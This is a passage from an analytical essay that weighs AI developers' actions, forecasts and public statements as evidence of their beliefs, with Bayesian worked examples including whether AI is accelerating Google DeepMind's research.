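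Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported later that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be 2.2% of the total after two years.

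If leaders who thought the problem urgent would have delivered the computing power with probability 0.6, and leaders who did not with probability 0.2, then failing to deliver has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. That lowers a reader's probability that the leaders thought it urgent from 50% to 33%. The failure is evidence about the people who allocated the chips, while Leike's resignation over the company's priorities suggests that his own concern was genuine.

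OpenAI closed its AGI readiness team later the same year, and Platformer reported in February 2026 that the company had also disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the members to other jobs. Counting teams is a crude measure, because researchers can continue the same work elsewhere in a company. Computing power is harder to relabel, so a developer could show how seriously it takes safety by publishing the share of its computing power that goes to safety research each quarter. It would have to define safety research carefully, since the same experiment may make a model both safer and more useful.

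### Commitments that companies weakened

A public commitment constrains a company only as long as breaking or rewriting it has serious consequences for the company. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced this promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", a set of goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself on. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to commit to stopping alone while competitors advanced rapidly.

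*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two problems that help explain the change. The paper is about how the United States could reassure its adversaries, but both problems also affect companies. First, the rewards of breaking a promise may grow until they exceed the penalty. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made its promise, so a pause that reduced its value by 1% would have cost $40 million. At the $1.4 trillion valuation it sought in November 2026, the same pause would cost $14 billion. Second, the aims of whoever made the promise may change, because different people take charge or the same people come to want different things.

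Other developers have loosened or missed commitments too. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published one in August.

These companies might still believe in the danger but have decided that stopping on their own would not reduce it. Anthropic's leaders sounded more alarmed in the months after they dropped the pause than before. The new policy is therefore some evidence of what Anthropic will do if its rivals keep going, but little evidence of how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

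The S-1 supports that reading. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also took the core business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which Amodei wants governments to limit. The evaluators are therefore the easiest of Amodei's proposals to test now, since outsiders can check whether they arrive and what access they get.

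Anthropic kept a different commitment in the same week that it dropped the pause. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, the company refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". By early March, Anthropic was preparing to sue, according to The Information's *AI Agenda*. The contract was worth at most $200 million, but the label could also have driven away customers that worked with the military.

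OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. Altman said its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, though critics thought the wording left the military wide discretion. The speed of the deal shows that Anthropic had a real alternative to refusing.

Suppose Anthropic would have refused with probability 0.5 if its leaders seriously objected to these uses and 0.1 if they did not. The second probability is above zero because refusing also won the company admiration from the public and its own staff. The ratio is 5, so a reader who initially thought it 50% likely that the leaders seriously objected should raise that to 83%. But the objection concerned particular military uses of current models, so Anthropic's leaders could have held it without thinking that AI might wipe out humanity.

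### Shares, bets and insurance

People's personal finances can reveal what they believe, as the homes that mortgage managers bought before the 2008 crash did. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, so staff may have held back because they expected the price to rise.

But prudence explains much of what employees do with their shares. Suppose an engineer has $10 million in shares and little else, and thinks there is a 70% chance that they will triple in value and a 30% chance that they will become worthless. On average, the shares will be worth 2.1 times as much, but selling some to buy a house is still sensible. A colleague who doubts the company's technology might sell the same amount.

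Share sales reveal even less about whether employees fear extinction. Money is useful only to people who survive, so an employee who fears a catastrophe still has a good reason to keep their shares if they expect the company to prosper should the catastrophe not happen.

Once a company is listed in the United States, its directors and senior officers must report their trades within two business days. Many sell under plans they adopted at least 90 days earlier, so their sales reflect what they knew when they made the plan. Underwriters usually stop insiders from selling for several months after a listing, so a lack of sales by Anthropic's executives this winter would not be a sign of confidence. It would be more informative if several executives suddenly cancelled their selling plans.

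Prediction markets let people bet on narrower questions. The Information reported in December 2025 that companies were rushing to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on questions such as when a model would come out. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee over such trades.

A bet puts a clearer limit on what someone believes than a share sale does. Someone who buys a contract for 40 cents that pays $1 if a model launches by June probably thinks the chance is above 40%, unless the bet offsets some other risk. However, outsiders usually can't tell whether the buyer works at the company, and most available bets are about launch dates or benchmark scores. A trader may know when a model will launch and have no opinion about whether it is safe.

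Insurance looks more relevant to danger, but how much a company buys depends heavily on what insurers will sell. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter said the figure was much lower. In November, several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies.

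Suppose a company pays $9 million a year for $300 million of insurance. On expected value alone, the insurance is worth buying if the company thinks a full loss is more than 3% likely that year. But the company might pay as much for a smaller risk, because a large claim could ruin it or because a customer requires the insurance. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they have little reason to insure against damage that would bankrupt the company many times over. A developer that fears a trillion-dollar disaster might therefore buy no more insurance than one that fears only copyright lawsuits.

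### Lobbying and political spending

Many executives have called for regulation, and their lobbying can show which rules they would accept. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to adopt safety plans and let the state sue over serious failures. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

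Altman may have changed his mind, or he may always have preferred a federal law. Less charitably, he may have supported licensing only while it was unlikely to happen. In any case, his 2023 testimony was weak evidence that OpenAI feared its models enough to accept binding limits on them, because the testimony had no consequences for the company until someone wrote a bill.

OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill is more ambiguous. Wired reported in April 2026 that the bill would protect developers from liability for disasters, such as one that kills 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Any company's lawyers would welcome less liability, however small the risk, so the support is very weak evidence that OpenAI expects disasters.

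In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove from SB 1047 the state's power to act before a disaster had happened. Critics saw this as an attempt to weaken the bill. After legislators amended it, Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The request fits poorly with a fear of extinction, because a lawsuit afterwards would come too late. But Anthropic said it made the request because regulators did not yet know enough to prescribe good safety practices, and someone who feared extinction could believe that too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and by late 2026 Amodei was asking Congress to limit how fast companies could use AI to improve itself.

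A company's support for a rule is better evidence if complying would hurt it more than its rivals. SB 53 mostly required developers to publish the kinds of safety documents that Anthropic already published, so Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. A company would give up more by supporting a law that slowed every leading developer, although even that law might help whichever company was ahead. Musk supported SB 1047, which would have covered xAI, but he did so in a single social media post and did not have to spend anything on the campaign.

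In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion, so the donation was about 0.015% of it. The donation hurt Anthropic more politically than financially, because it further antagonised officials who were already hostile to the company. A company that wanted only a reputation for safety could have gained one by publishing another essay, with less expense and political harm.

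A political fund called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman's donations are hard to reconcile with a belief that states should regulate AI developers soon, but easier to square with a belief that AI is dangerous and that 50 different state laws would make matters worse. He gave the money personally, so his donations are also poor evidence of what OpenAI's researchers think.

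Meta fought SB 1047 and has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political funds. Its lobbying matched what its leaders said, since they had spent years publicly playing down the danger of AI. This consistency doesn't prove that they were sincere, because a company that privately feared AI but disliked regulation would have said and done the same.

### Which acts separate believers from non-believers

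The best evidence of what a company believes comes from cases where it turned down money that a competitor accepted. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest example here, though it shows an objection to particular uses. Long computing contracts are also good evidence if the company itself would bear the loss, but they show what it believes about future demand. The most useful evidence of beliefs about catastrophe would be a developer giving safety researchers a large, measured share of its computing power for several years, or slowing down while its rivals did not. No leading developer has clearly done either on a large scale.

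Modest purchases, ordinary share sales and low insurance cover are consistent with too many beliefs to reveal much about which one a developer holds. Promises that apply only if everyone else agrees also reveal little, at least until the others have agreed. When an act seems to contradict a statement, a reader should write down the payoffs, as in the purchasing example, and check whether a sincere person facing them would have done the same thing.

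## Checking past statements against what happened

Once a forecast's deadline has passed, outsiders can compare the forecast with what happened. A fair comparison needs the speaker's exact words, the date of the statement, the deadline, a measure of success and a source that can settle whether the forecast was right. Ideally, outsiders write these down before looking at the outcome.

The forecast "AI will soon write most software" is too vague to check. Outsiders with the right data could check a version that specifies a date, a threshold and a body of code, such as "by September 10, 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merges into its shared code". That version is one reading of a forecast Amodei made in March 2025, and people still disagree about whether it is what he meant.

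### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei made the forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations. In CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and adds that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. The word "may" makes the twelve-month claim almost impossible to prove wrong, so only the 90% forecast is worth scoring.

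He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. The answer in autumn 2025 depended heavily on both:

| What counts | Estimated share written by AI | Had it reached 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Production code everywhere | 20–25% | No |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than 50% | Unclear |
| Code merged by certain Anthropic teams | About 90% | Yes |

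The worldwide figure has the weakest support. It comes from The Information, which asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an "F" and an estimate based on industry surveys. The other three figures come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. Its author had predicted that the forecast would fail, so he had a small stake in the answer too.

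In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether the model was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, and Amodei replied that it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". The qualification got less attention than the claim. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, for example, ran the headline *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

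In mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a more careful figure, saying that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May. A footnote explained that when Anthropic's leaders said 90% or more, they were including scripts and experimental code. The company also said that the merged share had been in the low single digits before it launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Amodei was therefore forecasting a very large change, and if Redwood Research's estimate is right, about half of it had happened seven months later.

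The merged share probably passed 90% last summer. Anthropic said in its amended S-1 that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) ("Anthropic discloses that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase contributions in September 2026"). That brief is machine-written, but Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) gives the same figure. The September and May figures may count contributions differently. If they are comparable, the change took 14 to 18 months instead of three to six.

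So Amodei was wrong about the date but right about the trend. Some of his critics did worse. John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, had set a calendar reminder to check the forecast after a year, expecting to laugh at it. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), he concluded that Amodei hadn't been exactly right but guessed, without offering data, that AI might by then be writing 90% of all new code.

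The forecast was also less important than it sounded, because engineers whose tools write 90% of their code don't get ten times as much done. As Kwa (2026) points out in a note for METR, AI may use more lines for the same job, and people may ask it for code that is barely worth having.

### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, dropped the word "plausible" and wrote that OpenAI was tracking towards the intern. The headline also presented a related goal for 2028 as something OpenAI "will have".

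On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had itself set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

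OpenAI's evidence is mixed. Its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but OpenAI used another AI agent to judge success. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. That is consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. But these results are little evidence of how agents perform on tasks lasting a few days. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

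The fair score is "met by OpenAI's own definition, and unconfirmed by anyone else". OpenAI could have arranged an outside test, for example by giving the same twenty three-day tasks to its system and to some human interns, then asking outside researchers to grade the results without knowing who had done the work.

### A claim that was too cautious, and one that OpenAI staff withdrew

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. A claim that something will never happen can be checked without a deadline, because one counterexample refutes it. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun could reply that producing the right words is different from understanding physics,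 but then he should have said what would count as learning.

The withdrawn claim was about a result that OpenAI thought it already had. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems came from a website run by Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, who called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. Bloom listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution himself, and GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the result, apologised and confirmed that the model had only searched the literature.

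Finding forgotten papers was still useful, and the error isn't evidence about what later models could prove. But it does show why the source of the answer matters, since anyone who relied only on the website's label would have scored Weil's claim as true.

### Scoring a probability

When a forecast includes a probability, the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score:

(probability given − outcome)²

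The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

In the same talk as his forecast about code, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two, three or perhaps four years, AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. With 75% as his estimate and March 2029 as the deadline, he will score (0.75 − 1)² ≈ 0.06 if this happens and (0.75 − 0)² ≈ 0.56 if it doesn't.

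Amodei gave no probability for the code forecast, but Redwood Research suggested that his wording implied about 65% within six months. If only code merged at Anthropic counts, the forecast failed, and he scores 0.65² ≈ 0.42, where lower is better. A sceptic who had said 30% would have scored 0.09. Because the 65% is Redwood Research's interpretation, the 0.42 reflects its reading of Amodei as much as his accuracy.

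At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei was asked about his forecast that AI would match Nobel laureates by 2026 or 2027. He said he didn't think it would turn out to be far off, and that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do. On the same stage, Hassabis stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate than natural science because a computer can check the answers, whereas natural science needs experiments and someone has to think of the question.

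Hassabis will score 0.25 whatever happens, so the Brier score can't show on its own whether his forecast was good, but it can help compare him with Amodei. If AI meets both men's descriptions by March 2029, Amodei's 75% forecast will score better than Hassabis's 50%, with 0.06 against 0.25. If it meets neither by the end of 2030, Hassabis will score better, with 0.25 against 0.56. But Hassabis's description is stricter, since it covers every human cognitive ability, while Amodei's covers work on a computer. A system could meet only Amodei's, and then the two forecasts would not have conflicted.

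The period covered by Amodei's remark about software engineers ends in January 2027. Engineers were already saying in January 2026 that they had stopped writing code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, hadn't written any for more than two months. But software engineers also decide what to build and check that it works. Udinmwen's November article says OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. That is evidence against "all", though perhaps not against "most". Because Amodei said "might", his remark would not be clearly wrong even if AI fell short of "most".

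### Accuracy and sincerity

Whether a forecast came true is poor evidence of what the speaker believed when making it, since an insincere forecast can turn out right by luck and a sincere one can be wrong. Suppose an executive had given the 90% figure in March 2025 to sell coding tools, without believing it. By late 2026, it would have looked like foresight that was only a year early. The pattern of the speaker's errors and explanations over time is more useful evidence.

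One sign is whether the errors help the speaker, as three of the errors above did. Anthropic sells coding tools, Weil was promoting GPT-5, and LeCun favoured an approach to AI that did not rely on text alone. If errors were equally likely to help or hurt the speaker, all three would help by chance one time in eight. But people remember convenient errors because they look suspicious. OpenAI also underestimated how well its models could hack, and Anthropic underestimated demand, ran short of computing power and lost sales.

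Even a long run of convenient errors would not prove dishonesty. Schwardmann and colleagues found that it took debaters only minutes to believe whatever helped their side, so we should expect sincere executives to make convenient errors too. Such a run is a good reason to discount the speaker's next forecast, but it is much weaker evidence that the speaker is lying.

Giving different audiences different forecasts at the same time is more suspicious. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. A few days later, Amodei gave his CFR audience a range that began in March 2027 and ended in 2029. Officials deciding on policy got the more urgent date. The difference is small and could be carelessness. Amodei was answering questions aloud, while lawyers and policy staff would have reviewed the written submission. The case would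 be clearer if a chief executive repeatedly gave investors early dates and regulators late ones. Emphasis can also change with the audience. Mowshowitz described parts of Anthropic's S-1 as familiar material performed for "the investor circuit".

How a speaker responds to being wrong is often the best sign of what they believe. Bubeck apologised promptly and said exactly what had been wrong. Amodei first called his forecast "absolutely true", then qualified it when Benioff pressed him. Anthropic's later footnote explained the two ways of counting but didn't mention the forecast. Redwood Research was more troubled by the failure to admit the missed forecast than by the miss itself. It also noted that people often misquote Amodei, particularly by dropping the "may" from his twelve-month claim.

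Suppose a sincere forecaster would plainly admit a miss like this with probability 0.5, and an insincere one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio for not admitting it is then 0.5 / 0.8 ≈ 0.63, which lowers a reader's probability that the forecaster was sincere from 50% to about 38%. The drop is moderate because many sincere people also dislike admitting mistakes.

### Definitions that move

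Many forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are impossible to score because the term has more than one definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. An AI system could make that much money without outperforming people at most jobs, or it could outperform them but earn less because competitors had copied it.

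A few weeks after that report, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Dahlgren quotes the line in *From the AI company storybook* and argues that such statements become pretty uninformative because the meaning of AGI keeps changing. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, so there would at least be a source other than the company itself.

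A company can have good reasons to change a definition, because people learn more about what matters as the technology improves. Amodei's description of AI that can do any remote job, for example, is easier to test than "AGI". A change is more worrying when a company makes the target easier near the deadline without saying so. When Altman announced the research intern in 2025, he wrote that it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI's definition in September 2026 didn't mention the scale. The omission may be harmless, since researchers care more about what the intern can do than how many chips it uses, but a reader who had recorded the original wording would have noticed it.

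### A good record as an investment

An accurate record may not show that a speaker is honest. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who relies on the same adviser repeatedly. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener doesn't know which, but can check each piece of advice afterwards. An enemy has a reason to tell the truth for a while, because each accurate report makes the listener more trusting. The enemy then lies when the stakes are high enough to be worth losing that trust.

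Suppose a dishonest company could gain 5 by exaggerating a minor result, with an 80% chance that someone would find out. If investors' trust will be worth 50 when the company sells shares next year, it loses by exaggerating:

5 − 0.8 × 50 = −35

At the share sale, exaggerating might be worth 50, while the trust it would still need afterwards is worth only 10. The company then gains by exaggerating:

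50 − 0.8 × 10 = 42

Until the sale, a patient, dishonest company's record would look much like an honest one's. If an honest company has an 80% chance of compiling an accurate record on minor matters and a patient, dishonest one has a 70% chance, such a record should raise a reader's confidence in the company's honesty only from 50% to 53%. Accurate statements deserve more weight when the company had much to gain from lying at the time.

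At the CFR event, the interviewer said a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. Amodei defended the company's sincerity by listing things it had done, and added that its commitments had "held up pretty well". Eleven months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind. This fits the enemy in Sobel's model, who keeps promises while they demand little and breaks one when it demands a lot. But a sincere company could also have dropped the promise if it had concluded that pausing alone would achieve nothing.

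### How much a handful of forecasts can show

Few statements by frontier developers have a clear deadline and measure, and fewer still include a probability. Of the forecasts above, Amodei's about code and LeCun's about text-trained models missed, OpenAI met its own definition, and the Davos forecasts remain open. Weil's post reported a result, so it shows how carefully he checked his facts but not how well he predicts.

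These forecasts are far too few to rank the companies. Even ten wouldn't be enough, because someone guessing at random on ten yes-or-no questions would get at least seven right about 17% of the time. Amodei's code forecast took three or four times as long to come true as he expected, but that doesn't mean all his other forecasts will too.

A small record can still support narrower judgments. Amodei's spoken figures for the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude have been looser than the company's written ones, so readers should prefer the written figures and check what they measure. The next claims to check are Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 and OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither company has agreed to let outsiders decide whether it has succeeded, so anyone who plans to judge the results should publish their criteria now.

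## Combining the evidence in a worked case

Two of Google DeepMind's public statements about AI's effect on the lab's research seem hard to reconcile. In October 2026 the lab reported no significant speed-up. On November 29 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI-assisted improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Do the lab's leaders believe AI is already speeding up their research substantially?

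The question needs to specify particular people, a date and a threshold. A workable version is "On November 30, 2026, did most of the executives who run Gemini's development believe that AI was making their models improve at least 1.5 times as fast as they would without it?" The threshold of 1.5 is arbitrary, but without one, two readers could agree on all the evidence and still answer differently.

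### What Google has said

Google published the October finding in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. One heading reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the next says that some components are becoming automated but humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

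Google had some reason to prefer this conclusion. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels for machine learning research and sets out how the company should respond to each. If Google had found a large acceleration, it might have had to take extra precautions.

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that AI systems now help the lab's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next generation. He called this a major factor in both the quality of the models and the faster launches, but did not claim that the process runs without people. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

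He had reasons to sound confident. When he replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Gemini work in August, SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and gave it no chance of catching up. By the time of the interview, Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. Customers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were spending more on Google's models than on OpenAI's, according to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026) ("Google releases four models in seven weeks, and its chief credits AI self-improvement"). A new chief whose lab analysts had dismissed would want people to think it was at the frontier. But if he had only wanted credit for his management, he could have attributed the gains to the reorganisation.

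Google also published research in September on how scientists in general use AI. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week. In a 45-hour week, that means doing the same work in 38 hours, a speed-up of 45 / 38 ≈ 1.18. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and needing people to check AI's output, so the effect on finished research may be smaller. Some of the paper's co-authors work at DeepMind and clearly distinguish faster tasks from faster science, though the paper doesn't show what DeepMind's executives think about their own lab.

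### Whether the two statements conflict

Kavukcuoglu could agree with the October finding. "End-to-end" acceleration refers to the whole process of producing a better model, and AI can greatly speed up one part of that process without changing the total much. Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it three times as fast. The project then takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the original time, so it runs only 1.25 times as fast, though a manager might still call AI a major factor.

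The two statements may also use different baselines. Google's index compares recent progress with past progress, while Kavukcuoglu was describing what contributed to the recent gains. Suppose the index rises 12 points a year, as it always has, but would now rise only 8 without AI because researchers have used up the easy improvements. AI would then account for a third of the gains and make progress 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the index would show no acceleration.

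The October report and the interview also cover different periods. The report assessed Argon, and Google released three more models before the interview. But the launch schedule is poor evidence of acceleration, because the four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a lab can develop such variants side by side.

So the statements don't contradict each other. They are still evidence for opposite conclusions, because executives who saw a large effect would be less likely to approve the October wording and more likely to talk as Kavukcuoglu did.

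### What is known about OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern. That was a claim about which tasks an agent can perform, so it doesn't imply any particular overall speed-up.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

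Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's public and private versions of the same assessment. Here the public version wasn't false, but it left out a doubt that mattered because Anthropic has a formal threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

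The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

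From the benchmark data alone, METR estimated a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The gap could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check how METR weighed it.

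The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turned METR's figures into an estimate of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it at 1.7 times. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, and the causes multiply each other, the arithmetic is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The 1.7 depends on METR's estimate of 2, so any error in that estimate carries over. Starting from 1.3 or 3 instead gives about 1.2 or 2.4. Lifland and colleagues considered a value of 1.7 to be five months ahead of their earlier AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

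### A starting estimate

None of these figures comes from Google, but they help with the prior odds. Google has access to similar methods and also uses AI for most of its code, so there may be a 50% chance that AI really is speeding up its research by a factor of 1.5 or more. If it is, most of the executives might believe so with probability 0.65, since they could miss the effect or attribute it to something else. If it isn't, they might still believe so with probability 0.15. The starting estimate is then

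0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.40

These are judgements, and a reasonable reader could start anywhere from 25% to 55%. The starting estimate already uses what is known about OpenAI and Anthropic, so that evidence can't appear again in the list below.

### Giving each item a ratio

The probabilities in this table are also judgements. The last column shows how far the ratio could plausibly move.

| Item | Probability if the executives believe it | Probability if they don't | Likelihood ratio | Plausible range |
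|---|---|---|---|---|
| October report of no significant acceleration | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15–0.9 |
| Kavukcuoglu's "major factor" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.2–4 |
| Agents control some computing power | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1–2 |
| Google's research on scientists | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9–1.1 |

The ratio for the October report has a wide range because the finding's meaning depends on the baseline. If Google's executives use "acceleration" only for a departure from the past trend, those who believed in a large effect could honestly approve the finding. The probability that they would do so might be 0.72, giving a ratio of 0.9. If they think the finding also covers what would have happened without AI, the probability might be 0.12 and the ratio 0.15. Google's use of a long-run index fits the trend reading, but Google also tried to explain why Argon scored above the trend and didn't name AI as the reason.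 The table uses a probability of 0.4, about halfway between the two.

For the interview, the uncertain number is the probability that an executive who did not believe in a large effect would have said the same thing. It might be 0.5 if everyone now expects frontier labs to talk about self-improvement, or 0.15 if Kavukcuoglu would have avoided seeming to contradict his own lab's safety report. These give ratios of 1.2 and 4.

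Giving agents control of scarce computing power is an action as well as a claim, so it deserves some weight, but only a little because outsiders can't tell whether the agents control 1% of that power or half. The likelihood ratio also has to account for the interview, since an executive who had just praised self-improvement would probably want to give an example.

Multiplying the starting odds of 2 to 3 by the four ratios gives

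(2 / 3) × 0.5 × 2 × 1.3 × 1 ≈ 0.87

which is a probability of about 46%. The October report and the November interview cancel out, and a reader ends up only slightly above the starting estimate. Someone who had read only one of them would have reached 25% from the report or 57% from the interview.

### When several items share a source

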